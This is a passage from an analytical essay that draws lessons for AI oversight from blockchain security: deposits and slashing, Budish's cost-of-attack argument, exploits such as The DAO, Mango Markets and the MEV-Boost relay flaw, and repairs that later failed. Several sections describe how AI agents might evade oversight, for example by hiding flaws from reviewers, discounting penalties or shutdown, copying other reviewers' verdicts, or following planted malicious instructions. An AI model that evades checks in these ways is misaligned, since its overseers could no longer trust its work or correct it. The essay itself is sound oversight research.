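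The guarantee requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 necessary steps is not stable. If each step independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the whole chain has a 37 percent chance, but if each has a 99.99 percent chance, the whole chain has a 90 percent chance. The estimator would have to tell those two probabilities apart at every step, which may be as hard as finding the error. The method is most useful if true claims usually have a more stable argument available, and nobody knows how often they do. The UK AI Security Institute still lists it as an open question under which assumptions debate fails.

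Experiments have given mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI systems argue than after hearing from one adviser. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) tested how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseen model and its overseer grows, measuring ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When the overseen model was 400 points stronger, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7 percent in debate and at most 13.5 percent in three other games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in code.

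*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that the choice of judge also matters. If weaker models can't benefit from a debate as people do, overseers can't safely save human time by using them as judges. They would have to limit debate to a small share of the work, so the systems they oversee would again have some chance of avoiding a check.

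## Can penalties outweigh the gain from cheating?

Catching a cheat deters others only if the penalty is large enough. Someone who weighs the odds will stay honest if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from cheating.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a proposal for governing large groups of AI agents, applies this condition to deposits. Suppose an agent's operator deposits $10,000 and loses half of it for a proven offence, and checkers catch 80 percent of offences. The expected penalty is 0.8 × $5,000, or $4,000, so the deposit deters a theft of $3,000 but not one of $5,000.

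This assumes that thieves keep the money even if they're caught. If the system could also take the money back, a thief would keep it only one time in five, and the same deposit would deter thefts of up to $20,000. Optimistic rollups have this advantage because they hold withdrawals until the time for challenges has passed, but most blockchain payments are final within minutes.

### How the gain outgrows the deposit

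A designer usually sets the deposit once, but the possible gain from cheating depends on what other people do with the system afterwards. An oracle whose voters have staked $10 million may be safe while the contracts that rely on it hold $5 million. Anyone can write another contract that uses the oracle without telling its designers, and the total held may reach $50 million while the stake stays the same. Similarly, a company might post a deposit for an AI agent that pays small invoices, and a customer might later let the agent run the payroll.

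The gain from cheating can also jump briefly, as MEV did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Deposits in a blockchain's own currency lose value when that currency's price falls, even if the money they protect is in dollars. Some gains never appear on the blockchain, such as the profit from a bet that the currency will fall.

When an Ethereum validator acting alone signs two conflicting blocks, it immediately loses about $11 at the December 2026 price of ether. In 2023 an attacker accepted a penalty that was a tiny fraction of the roughly $25 million it took from trading bots.

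### Budish's argument about Bitcoin

Bitcoin miners post no deposit, so the deterrent is the cost of the attack itself. In 2018 the economist Eric Budish argued in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* that this makes security very expensive. His reasoning has three steps:

1. Anyone may mine, and a miner with 1 percent of the computing power can expect 1 percent of the rewards. Digitopoly's *A limit to Bitcoin scale?* (2018) describes this as a contest with open entry. New miners keep joining until the cost of mining a block is about equal to the payment for it.
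2. An attacker has to outdo all the honest miners for as long as the attack lasts. The cost of the attack therefore depends on how much the honest miners are spending at the time.
3. Since that spending equals the payments, the payments have to be large compared with what an attacker could gain.

Bitcoin is safe only when *P* > *V*/*k*, where *P* is the payment for each block, *V* is the gain from an attack and *k* is the attack's net cost measured in block payments.

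*Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) puts the average payment to Bitcoin miners in recent years at about $250,000 a block, or $36 million a day. If an attack has a net cost of ten block payments, Bitcoin is safe against attacks that would gain less than $2.5 million. To deter an attack worth $1 billion, it would have to pay miners $100 million a block, or about $5.3 trillion a year. To deter one worth $30 billion, it would have to pay about $158 trillion a year, which is more than the world's annual output. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, the net cost is zero, because the attacker collects the block rewards that honest miners would have earned.

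Budish compares Bitcoin to a bank that can't call the police and must always have enough guards on duty to defeat any robbers. Ordinary banks need fewer guards because one police force can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters many robberies at little extra cost. Bitcoin also needs the same number of guards whether a payment is small or huge.

Two later papers suggest that attacks could be even cheaper than Budish supposed:

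- *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) points out that an attacker could bribe miners instead of buying machines. If a successful attack would cost a miner $1 million, but the miner's help raises the chance of success by only 1 percentage point, a bribe of just over $10,000 is enough.
- *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (2023) argues that controlling most of the computing power can itself be profitable, so that an attack may cost less than nothing. It concludes that security has to rest on social forces outside the protocol.

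*More (or Less) Economic Limits of the Blockchain* (2019) extends Budish's analysis to systems that use stakes. According to *Pravuil* (2021), it found that these systems cost as much as mining, but the money is tied up in deposits instead of spent on machines and electricity.

An attacker may also want to damage Bitcoin rather than profit from it. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) cites an estimate that a well-funded government could afford a week-long attack.

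### What an attacker could lose

Budish suggests that Bitcoin has nevertheless survived because its miners use specialized machines that are worthless for anything else. If an attack ruined the value of those machines, the attacker would lose the whole investment as well as the running costs. Budish estimates that this would make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive.

The machines could lose their value if the attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin and its price collapsed. Users could also agree to change the calculation that mining requires, which would make every existing machine worthless. Either outcome would hurt honest miners as much as the attacker. In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden add that there is little evidence that reversing payments makes a currency's price crash.

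Attacking a currency can be profitable when mining it doesn't require specialized machines. People mined Ethereum Classic with ordinary graphics cards, which they could also use for other currencies or rent out. In August 2020 an attacker rented computing power for about $200,000 and reversed payments worth about $5.6 million, according to the analytics firm Bitquery. The gain was nearly thirty times the cost. The attacker didn't own the machines, so it had no investment in them to lose. Two more attacks followed that month.

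### When slashing can punish only the guilty

Slashing is meant to take an attacker's deposit without hurting anyone else. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden worked out when this is possible.

Penalties can't outweigh the gain from cheating if honest participants may go offline and the attacker controls at least half the resources. Suppose two groups of equal size each build their own version of the record, and one group keeps its version secret at first. Someone who arrives after both versions are public can't tell which one was kept secret. Any rule that punished the guilty group would punish the innocent one if their roles were reversed. This result covers Bitcoin and similar systems.

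It is also impossible if messages can be delayed indefinitely and the attacker controls at least a third of the stake. The attacker can send conflicting information to two groups that can't reach each other, then sell its stake before they communicate and discover the conflict.

But a system can punish cheaters without punishing honest stakers if all honest stakers stay active, messages arrive within a known time, and the attacker has less than two thirds of the stake. The conflicting signatures prove who cheated, and the proof spreads before the cheater can withdraw their stake. This is a reason for Ethereum to make validators wait before withdrawing their deposits.

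Ethereum has never had to use slashing to stop an attack of this kind. By late 2025 the network had slashed roughly 500 validators out of more than a million, mostly because of mistakes. Typically, an operator worried about downtime runs the same validator on two machines, and both sign. In February 2021 the staking company Staked lost part of the deposits of 75 validators after a configuration error. Another 39 validators were slashed in September 2025, again because of operator errors.

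The small number may mean that the threat works, or that few people wanted to attack. Either way, honest operators pay most of the fines. Since the penalty grows with the number of validators slashed around the same time, a software bug shared by thousands of validators could cost their owners as much as a conspiracy would. Overseers of AI would face a similar problem, because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at the same time.

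### One deposit behind several promises

Restaking lets validators use the same staked ether to secure both Ethereum and other services, such as oracles. EigenLayer made the idea popular. Validators earn more from the same deposit, and a new service doesn't have to attract its own stake. Hua and colleagues mention restaking as a way to make deposits for AI agents cheaper.

One deposit may have to deter several thefts at once. Suppose an operator pledges the same $1 million deposit to three services and could steal $400,000 from each. The deposit is more than enough to deter any one theft, but the operator could rob all three for $1.2 million and lose only $1 million. A penalty on one service can also weaken the deterrent on the others. If the operator loses $700,000 for an honest mistake on one service, only $300,000 is left to deter it from stealing $400,000 from either of the others.

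Buterin warned in 2023 that if a large service built on restaking failed, its users might press the Ethereum community to rescue them by changing the blockchain, as the community did after the attack on The DAO. He saw less harm in restaking if everyone involved accepted that they would bear their own losses.

### Mango Markets and the courts

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform run by smart contracts. It required borrowers to put up collateral, but it valued some of that collateral at a price a borrower could move.

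In October 2022 a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used two accounts to sell himself contracts tied to the price of Mango's own token, MNGO. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, which drove its price up more than tenfold in less than an hour. One of his accounts showed a large profit on paper, and Mango's software let him borrow about $110 million of other users' money against it. When the price fell back, the collateral was worth far less than the loans.

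Eisenberg publicly identified himself and called the episode a "successful and legal trading strategy". He said he had negotiated a settlement with Mango's insurance fund so that users would keep their money, according to Cointelegraph's *US prosecutors oppose Mango Market exploiter's motion for acquittal*. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million and they agreed not to seek criminal charges. The deal didn't bind prosecutors, who charged him anyway.

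A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024 (TRM Labs, *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*, 2025). On May 23, 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) noted that prosecutors could still retry the commodities charges.

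Part of the problem was that prosecutors tried Eisenberg in New York, although he had traded from Puerto Rico. According to Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025), they justified the venue by arguing that a company with staff in Manhattan had helped detect the manipulation, and that an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried and failed to withdraw money. The judge ruled that neither event was an essential part of what Eisenberg did.

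On the wire fraud charge, the judge also found that Eisenberg hadn't lied to Mango. The platform had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button meant promising to repay. Mango's software had measured the collateral's market value itself.

Supporters of "code is law", the idea that people may do anything a blockchain program allows, welcomed the ruling. But WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's rules.

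Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a brief filed on December 22 that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They added that people could change or pause the software, and did so in response to Eisenberg. No decision on the appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026. Eisenberg has been serving an unrelated four-year sentence for child sexual abuse material that investigators found when they arrested him.

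The Supreme Court has since considered where to hold such trials in another case, *Abouammo v. United States*, and ruled that a trial must take place where the accused acted, rather than where the effects were felt. Anello and Albert (2026), in *Has SCOTUS Scrapped Local Feds' Expansive View of Venue?*, expect the decision to leave the existing wire fraud rules largely intact.

Courts can impose penalties far larger than any deposit, which is the advantage Budish sees in ordinary law. In this case the deterrent was slow and unreliable. The conviction came 18 months after the trades and was overturned 13 months later. The suspect was also unusually easy to find, because he had named himself. A platform can improve its chances in court by writing down what its rules are for and what users promise, instead of leaving everything to the code. The same would apply to a contract for an AI agent,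 though only a person or a company could be taken to court over it.

### Who pays when an AI agent misbehaves?

Under Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme, the company that provides the agent pays. Ordinary contracts protect customers less. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limited most claims to twelve months of fees.

Hua and colleagues tested how often their system could detect broken promises from an agent's activity records. The table shows the results and the penalty needed at each detection rate to deter a violation worth $1,000 to whoever pays the fine.

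| Test | Detected from existing records | Penalty needed | Detected from fuller records | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents facing planted malicious instructions | 93% | $1,070 | Not tested | – |
| Customer-service agents | 18% | $5,590 | 60% | $1,670 |
| All tests, including office tasks | 64% | $1,570 | 80% | $1,250 |

The customer-service agents often asked for permission in ordinary conversation, so the records didn't show what the customer had approved. Adding a formal approval step more than tripled the detection rate.

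These penalties are minimums, because they assume that users report every violation the system could detect. The system raised false alarms on 6.7 percent of the runs in which the agent had kept its promises. If users claimed the penalty for every false alarm, a penalty of $1,570 would cost an honest provider an average of $105 per run. Raising the penalty to deter larger violations would raise this cost.

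The scheme's payment rules weaken the deterrent further. In one example, the provider pays 0.1 ether, about $143, when an agent emails someone who isn't on the approved list. The payment is the same whether the email contains a lunch invitation or a trade secret. A user can collect only once per promise in each session, so after the first violation, the agent can break that promise again in that session without the provider paying more. The provider could also provoke violations in its own sessions and pay the deposit back to itself before real users claimed it. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it would be publicly visible and damage the provider's reputation. They leave open how large the payments and deposits should be.

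AgentCity makes an agent's human owner liable for its misconduct. Every agent is registered to a person, and any agent or tool it creates belongs to the same person. If an agent misbehaves, a panel of human adjudicators can freeze the agent, lower its reputation or take the owner's stake. Ruan and Zhang expect owners to keep their agents in line to avoid these losses. They admit that an owner who is willing to lose the money can continue the misconduct until someone detects it, and they leave this case out of their planned experiments.

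It is better to fine whoever could have prevented the harm. An owner chooses an agent's instructions and permissions but usually can't retrain the model behind it. If a fault in one company's model made thousands of agents misbehave, AgentCity would fine their owners, who couldn't have fixed the fault. A model's provider can fix the model and its safeguards but has less control over what customers ask for. Hua and colleagues still make the provider pay if a user tricks the agent into breaking a promise, because they think agents should withstand such tricks.

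Both schemes need someone to fine. Allen and colleagues point out that cryptocurrency lets agents make payments without the human account holder that banks require, and they warn of autonomous agents that nobody can stop. If an agent had no owner and had earned its own money, a fine could take that money, but no person or company would be liable for more.

### What could a model itself lose?

Bergemann and colleagues assume penalties can be unlimited, but a real company or person can pay only so much. Suppose an agent could gain its owner $10 billion by causing an equal amount of damage, with a 10 percent chance of detection. Deterring the owner would take a penalty of $100 billion, which almost nobody could pay. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this limit by giving the model itself a numerical penalty instead of a monetary one.

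It is less clear what those numbers mean to a model. Bergemann and colleagues consider the possibility that a model's preferences are the rewards it received in training. But they note that developers train models first to predict text and then with complicated rewards, so it is hard to tell what the resulting model is trying to achieve. On their more modest view, which requires only consistent choices, an outcome would count as a loss for a model if the model reliably gave up other things to avoid it. Overseers could test this, and would need to before relying on a penalty.

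During training, a penalty changes the model so that the punished behaviour becomes less likely, whether or not the model is averse to the penalty. After training, a penalty can influence the model only if the model expects it and chooses to avoid it. Bergemann and colleagues observe that a model's goals may depend on its instructions, such as an order to make a million dollars. An agent with that order has a reason to avoid fines, but an agent told to repair a program may have no use for money, so a fine might not affect its choices.

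Restricting what an agent can do works even if the agent doesn't care about penalties. To deter cheating that the restrictions don't prevent, the overseer could threaten to shut the agent down or withdraw its permissions. But an agent that will stop running when it finishes its task has little to lose from either threat, unless it cares about what happens afterwards.

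## Do repairs last?

When people find a way to profit from breaking a blockchain's rules, its developers and users can change the rules. Hu and Ruan ask whether a defence fixes the assumption that failed or only blocks the known exploit. A defence that only blocks the known exploit may fail as soon as someone finds a variation.

### The DAO and the fork

On June 17, 2016, an attacker drained about $50 million in ether from The DAO, according to DAO Wiki's *How-To withdraw funds from the withdrawal contract*. The DAO's program paid out each withdrawal before recording it, so the attacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. Fortune (2016) reported that volunteers then tried to take the money back by hacking, with partial success.

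The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from spending the money until July 27, according to Cryptonewz (2016), so Ethereum's users had 40 days to respond. The main proposal was a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the blockchain in two unless everyone adopts it. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that the foundation could not make this one alone.

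The fork took effect on July 20, a week before the deadline. It moved about 12 million ether, including money the volunteers had secured, into a contract that repaid investors 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Roughly 85 percent of miners adopted the fork, according to *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016).

Some of the others kept the original chain running as Ethereum Classic, the small network where attackers reversed payments in 2019 and 2020. The rescue therefore left a second network that was much cheaper to attack.

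Some investors never collected their money. In January 2026 the people responsible for about 75,000 unclaimed ether, then worth more than $220 million, assigned it to a fund for Ethereum's security, as DL News reported. Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) says the fund will stake 69,420 ether and expects to earn about $8 million a year. Ether has since lost about half its value, so the same return would now be worth closer to $4 million.

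The fork recovered the money and showed that Ethereum's users could overrule the code, but it set no rule for when they would do so again. In November 2017, a fault froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and a proposal to restore it by changing Ethereum's rules failed.

### Auctioning the order of transactions

MEV, the income from choosing the order of transactions, threatened to favour large validators. They could afford specialists to find profitable trades, while someone running a single validator at home could not. Since September 2022 most validators have used MEV-Boost, software developed by Flashbots that lets them auction the work:

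1. Traders called searchers find opportunities and send bundles of transactions to builders.
2. Builders assemble whole blocks and bid to have them used.
3. A relay, which both sides have to trust, checks the blocks. It shows the validator the highest bid and the block's header, a short summary that doesn't reveal the trades.
4. The validator signs the header, and the relay releases the full block.

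The relay hides the trades because a validator that saw them first could take the profit for itself.

Mancino and Sevim report that the system produced over 85 percent of blocks within two months of Ethereum's move to staking, and that validators kept about 90 percent of the profit. By December 2025 the system's share of blocks had passed 92.5 percent, according to Zhang and colleagues. The auction gave small validators access to income that large ones might otherwise have kept, but it didn't eliminate MEV.

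### The exploit of April 2023

In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno used a validator to take about $25 million from trading bots in 12 seconds. Many of the bots were carrying out sandwich attacks on other users. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023), which put the sum at about $20 million, attributed the loss to a flaw in most of the relays. A relay would release a block's contents if the validator sent a signed but invalid header, so the validator could see the bots' trades without being bound to the block that contained them.

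Developers released five patches in the following days, according to Konstantopoulos and Neuder (2023). The patches made the relays slower, and on April 6 the network discarded an unusual number of blocks. Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023) attributed part of the increase to the extra delay.

The patches stopped the attack the brothers had used. But the Ethereum Foundation described a more general attack that was harder to carry out but that relays in their existing form could not prevent. On April 21, someone claiming responsibility for the exploit disclosed another strategy. Robert Miller (2023) reported in *Disclosure* that, according to Flashbots' logs, nobody had used it.

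Nineteen months later, in November 2024, a security firm found a variation of the original flaw in a relay run by Titan, one of the largest builders (Asymmetric Research, *Corrupt Commitments*). Developers had introduced it with changes needed for an Ethereum upgrade, and only validators the relay trusted could have exploited it. A patch that works can therefore fail later when developers change the software around it for other reasons.

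### The trial

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and related conspiracies. A jury couldn't reach a verdict in November 2025, and on November 16, 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted them. She ruled that prosecutors had not shown the brothers made any material misrepresentation to their victims, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She said she was not deciding whether their conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws they weren't charged under.

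Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that Clarke described Ethereum as a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use, and compared the case to Mango Markets. She accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design. The relay's developers had relied on validators to follow that design, but the court couldn't treat breaching it as a lie.

Some crypto lawyers welcomed the ruling. Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center had worried that the prosecution's theory would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators.

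### Fewer and larger builders

In late 2022, no builder made more than a fifth of Ethereum's blocks. By September 2024, two builders, Titan and Beaverbuild, made 87.7 percent. BuilderNet, a newer network, had absorbed Beaverbuild's share by December 2025, but the market was still just as concentrated.

Zhang and colleagues examined every Ethereum transaction over two years to find out why. They identified 75 streams of transactions that went mainly to favoured builders and supplied 71 percent of builders' income from trading. A builder needs such streams to win auctions, but traders prefer to send them to builders that already win. The leading builders later kept their market share even when their income from these streams varied, so removing the streams might no longer restore competition.

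Zhang and colleagues conclude that the auction system itself produces concentration among builders. Builders gain from being large, some have information that others lack, and newcomers find it hard to enter. MEV-Boost protected validators from one form of concentration but moved the pressure to concentrate to builders.

When a few builders dominate, they can more easily keep particular users' transactions out of blocks, and a fault at one of them can disrupt the network. Trusted computing, which often relies on special hardware to protect programs from tampering, may limit what some builders can do, but users then have to trust the hardware. Allen and colleagues report that it now helps build nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

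### Replacing the relays

Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam, would make relays unnecessary by moving the auction into Ethereum's own rules, a design called enshrined proposer-builder separation (ePBS). Builders would hold a stake, and the network would automatically deduct winning bids from it.

ePBS also creates an incentive for builders to withhold block data when their trades go badly. Relays now prevent this because, under MEV-Boost, the relay publishes the block as soon as the validator commits to it, whereas under ePBS the builder publishes it. *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* (Mazorra, Öz and colleagues, 2025) explains that builders could watch prices for about eight seconds before deciding whether to withhold part of the data. If they did, the network would treat the block as empty, and the builder would still pay its bid but face no further penalty.

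Suppose a block contains $500 in ordinary income and a trade that is equally likely to gain or lose $5,000 within those eight seconds. A builder that has to publish the block earns $500 on average, before paying its bid. If it can withhold the block instead, it earns $5,500 when the trade goes well and nothing when it goes badly, an average of $2,750. The people on the other side of the trade bear the cost, and everyone else with a transaction in the withheld block has to wait.

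Mazorra and colleagues tested this on about 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025. Withholding would have been profitable in 0.82 percent of them on average, but in up to 6 percent on the most volatile days, when users most need their trades to go through. Three of the four researchers work for Flashbots and have an interest in the comparison, because the upgrade would make Flashbots' relay software unnecessary. The researchers propose shortening the window or fining builders that withhold. In the example, any fine above $4,500 would make publishing the better choice.

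Other repairs could make the problem worse. If the block contained $6,000 in ordinary income, the builder would publish it even after losing $5,000 on the trade. Much of that income can come from MEV that doesn't depend on outside prices, which developers are trying to reduce to protect users. As they succeed, builders give up less income by withholding a block.

The new design, ePBS, is also unlikely to reduce the concentration of builders. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (2026) notes that ePBS keeps the same kind of auction. Zhang and colleagues trace the concentration to the separation of builders from validators, which ePBS makes permanent.

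Building ePBS has been difficult. The Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026) called it a major sticking point, because Ethereum itself must now handle failures and disagreements between builders and validators. Glamsterdam went live on the Sepolia test network on October 6, according to the Ethereum Foundation (2026). Developers then postponed a second test on the Hoodi network to study how a separate change to fees would affect existing contracts. The new date is December 15, and the main network has no date yet, according to Cryptured's *Ethereum Sets 15 December for Glamsterdam on Hoodi Testnet* (2026). More than three and a half years after the exploit, Ethereum still relies on relays.

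### Choosing between competing chains

Ethereum's validators sometimes receive two competing versions of the latest blocks. Under the fork-choice rule, they build on the version with more votes, counting only each validator's latest vote.

In 2020, before Ethereum's staking system launched, Joachim Neu, Ertem Nusret Tas and David Tse of Stanford University described a balancing attack on this rule. An attacker creates two versions of the chain and holds back some of its own votes. Whenever one version pulls ahead, the attacker releases votes for the other. The honest validators stay split, so neither version gets the two thirds of the stake it needs to become final. In 2021 Caspar Schwarz-Schilling, Neu and colleagues showed that related attacks could work with a very small stake and without controlling how messages travel.

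Developers responded with proposer boost, which temporarily gives a block that arrives on time extra weight equal to 40 percent of the votes in its time slot. Suppose 100 validators vote in each slot and an attacker has split them evenly between two versions of the chain. A timely block now puts its version 40 votes ahead, so honest validators on both sides vote for that version. The attacker would need 40 held-back votes to restore the tie, instead of a few.

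In March 2022 Neu, Tas and Tse published a way around the repair. If a validator signed two conflicting votes, each computer counted the one it received first. An attacker could send the votes to each half of the network in a different order, so that the halves had different totals, and build up the difference over several slots until it outweighed the bonus. Developers changed the rule again to ignore validators caught signing conflicting votes.

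The repair also caused trouble. On May 25, 2022, the staking network discarded seven blocks in a row, though nobody had attacked it, because some validators had installed proposer boost and others had not. The incident did little harm because it came about four months before the network took over Ethereum's payments.

No one is known to have carried out a balancing attack on Ethereum. Researchers published each weakness and developers repaired it before anyone used it for profit, but such an attack would mostly disrupt the network and might earn the attacker little. The relays' flaw became known only after it had cost trading bots millions.

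### Copied ratings on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain that pays some people to run AI models and others, called validators, to rate those models by testing their answers. Validators earn more of its token, TAO, when their ratings agree with the stake-weighted ratings of other validators. Testing costs money, but the ratings were public, so a validator could skip the tests and copy other validators' ratings.

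Suppose an honest validator earns $100 and spends $30 on testing, for a profit of $70. A validator that copies the consensus earns the same $100 and spends almost nothing. It may earn more, because its ratings match the consensus closely. If enough validators copy, few are left to test the models.

In 2024 Bittensor's developers introduced concealed ratings. Validators commit to their ratings and reveal them later, so a copier can see only old ratings. A 2025 version encrypts the ratings and reveals them automatically at a set time, so validators can't keep them hidden.

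Hiding the ratings changes the incentive only if the models' rankings change while the ratings are hidden. If old ratings still earn a copier $90, copying is more profitable than honest validation, which earns $70. Once old ratings earn less than $70, honest validation is more profitable. Bittensor's documentation says that copying still works where the models perform steadily, and recommends demanding continual improvement from them.

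An overseer who rewards AI reviewers for agreeing with each other would have the same problem. Hiding the reviews until all are in would stop reviewers from copying each other's current reviews. But if most of the work is sound, a reviewer could still do well by repeating last week's verdict.

### Buterin's defences after ten years

In his 2016 essay, Buterin recommended four defences that he thought blockchain and AI researchers could share: delays, guardians with limited powers, formal verification and redundant teams.

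Delays have worked most clearly, because Ethereum's fork depended on The DAO's 40-day wait. Rollups now use the same idea, holding withdrawals for about a week. Beanstalk's emergency function had no such wait, and an attacker took its money in a single transaction.

But a delay helps only if someone is watching and can act. Synthetify's attacker posted proposals for two months without anyone voting against them. Hu and Ruan add that a warning is useless if it arrives after a payment is final, and that challengers may be unable to afford the fees when the network is congested. A delay also makes honest users wait, which is why ordinary payments and trades rarely have one.

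**Guardians with limited powers** were meant to be able to rescue a DAO without being able to steal from it. Optimism used such a power in August 2024, when it went back to relying on a trusted party after auditors found faults that no one had yet exploited.

In November 2023, two attackers made proposals at Indexed Finance, which had no guardian who could veto them. Members defeated the first proposal by luck, and the second attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. The first attacker had sold its tokens before voting ended, so anyone could have cancelled its proposal, but nobody did.

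Afterwards Indexed Finance's members handed control to a wallet that several former contributors operate together. Feichtinger and colleagues suggest milder safeguards, such as giving such a wallet only a veto, or forbidding any proposal to spend the whole treasury. A group that can only veto can block good proposals but can't take the money. Because the former contributors have full control, Indexed Finance now depends on their honesty and on how well they protect their keys. The exchange Bybit also required several people to approve transfers, but in 2025 thieves got them to sign a transaction by showing them a false version of it.

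**Formal verification** uses software to prove that a program has certain properties. One of Buterin's examples was a proof that a particular action can't happen in less than seven days. In 2020 the firm Runtime Verification checked the contract that accepts Ethereum validators' deposits and found faults before launch. No one is known to have stolen from that contract since.

A proof covers only the properties someone thought to state. Proving that Beanstalk's program counted votes correctly would not have protected it, because the attacker won the vote under the program's rules. Proofs about a program's source code also assume that the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, works correctly. In July 2023, a faulty compiler left trading pools on Curve open to the same kind of repeated withdrawal used against The DAO, and attackers took tens of millions of dollars.

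**Redundant teams** write separate versions of the same software so that one team's mistake doesn't stop the whole network. In April 2023, a bug affected Prysm, a program that about 40 percent of Ethereum's network used. Arbitrum (2023) estimated that the bug made the network lose five or six of every 32 blocks. By the same arithmetic, the network would have lost about 14 of every 32 if every validator had used Prysm.

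Redundancy did less to protect the relays, because Flashbots' relay software and a rival program, Dreamboat, both had the flaw that the Peraire-Bueno brothers exploited. Separate teams can easily share a mistaken assumption about what a validator might do, even though they are unlikely to make the same typing error. Redundant AI models carry a similar risk when they have learned from the same text.

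### Repairs for an AI overseer

Some of these repairs changed what people earn, as MEV-Boost did for small validators and concealed ratings did for copiers. Such repairs work without anyone judging individual cases, but designers have to predict how participants will respond. An overseer can change an AI's rewards and retrain it, but the AI may then learn a variation of the faulty behaviour that the new rewards don't cover. Overseers would so have to test for variations as well as the original fault, as researchers did with Ethereum's fork-choice rule.

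Other repairs restricted who could take part. UMA's list of approved proposers quickly reduced errors, although it left the token holders' vote unchanged. Restrictions are easy to apply to an AI, since an overseer can remove its internet access or its permission to make payments without knowing why it misbehaved. But they make the AI less useful, so the overseer will be under pressure to lift them once the incident is forgotten.

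The fork and Optimism's retreat both relied on people being able to overrule the system. People can deal with failures nobody predicted because they can consider what the rules were for. But The DAO's rescue was possible only because the theft was obvious, the money couldn't move for 40 days, and users could rewrite the record. If an AI agent emails a secret to a stranger, nobody can undo it, so a veto has to come before the email is sent. A 40-day wait also wouldn't help if the agent had hidden a flaw in a program and no reviewer could find it.

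The guardian's limited power may be the easiest part to copy. Buterin noted in 2016 that it resembled research on AI systems that people can safely interrupt. An overseer could let several people, or even a weaker AI, pause an agent without letting any of them give it orders. A mistaken pause would usually only cause a delay, so the overseer could let them act on suspicion, without waiting for the kind of proof that slashing requires.

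## Are blockchains a good guide to AI oversight?

Many blockchain failures were possible only because anyone could join. Attackers often took over DAOs by getting enough tokens to win a vote. A developer that has several AI models check each other's work doesn't sell votes to strangers, so no model could take over in this way. A model also couldn't pose as many reviewers if the developer starts every copy itself.

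The successes of blockchains may not carry over to AI oversight either. Budish and Buterin suggest that miners' costly machines and moral reluctance have helped protect Bitcoin. An AI model owns no machines, and nobody knows whether it has anything like moral reluctance. If the failures and the successes both depend on conditions that AI oversight lacks, an overseer can learn little from Buterin's 2016 comparison.

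### What a developer controls

The designers of a public blockchain publish its rules but do not choose who takes part. Participants can stay anonymous, and payments are normally final. An AI developer, by contrast, knows which models are taking part, can review an agent's work before it takes effect, and can suspend the agent at any time.

The developer can also try to change what the agent wants. MEV-Boost changed who received the income from ordering transactions, but traders remained as eager for profit as before. Training, however, can modify an AI's preferences in response to what it has done, as the UK AI Security Institute points out. Bergemann and colleagues point out that larger rewards may also cost the developer nothing.

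Repeated testing may be the most useful of these powers. A developer can put a model through the same temptation as many times as it likes, restarting it from the same point so that it remembers none of the earlier runs, but nobody can do this with a Bitcoin miner. If the model breaks a rule once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one violation.

These powers help only if the developer uses them. A smart contract can carry out the result of a vote automatically, but Allen and colleagues note that no such mechanism exists for an AI model that runs outside the blockchain. A company has to choose to obey its own oversight scheme, even when doing so delays a profitable product. Allen and colleagues add that AI companies have tried unusual forms of corporate governance meant to serve the public, but that these have proved vulnerable to pressure for profit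 from those who control resources such as computing power. In principle, a developer could post a deposit and forfeit it after failing to prove that it had trained a model as agreed. But existing methods of proof fall far short of what the most advanced models would require.

### When agents deal with strangers

A company whose AI agent buys services from other agents online has few of a developer's advantages. It can't retrain those agents or test them thousands of times, and it may not know who runs them.

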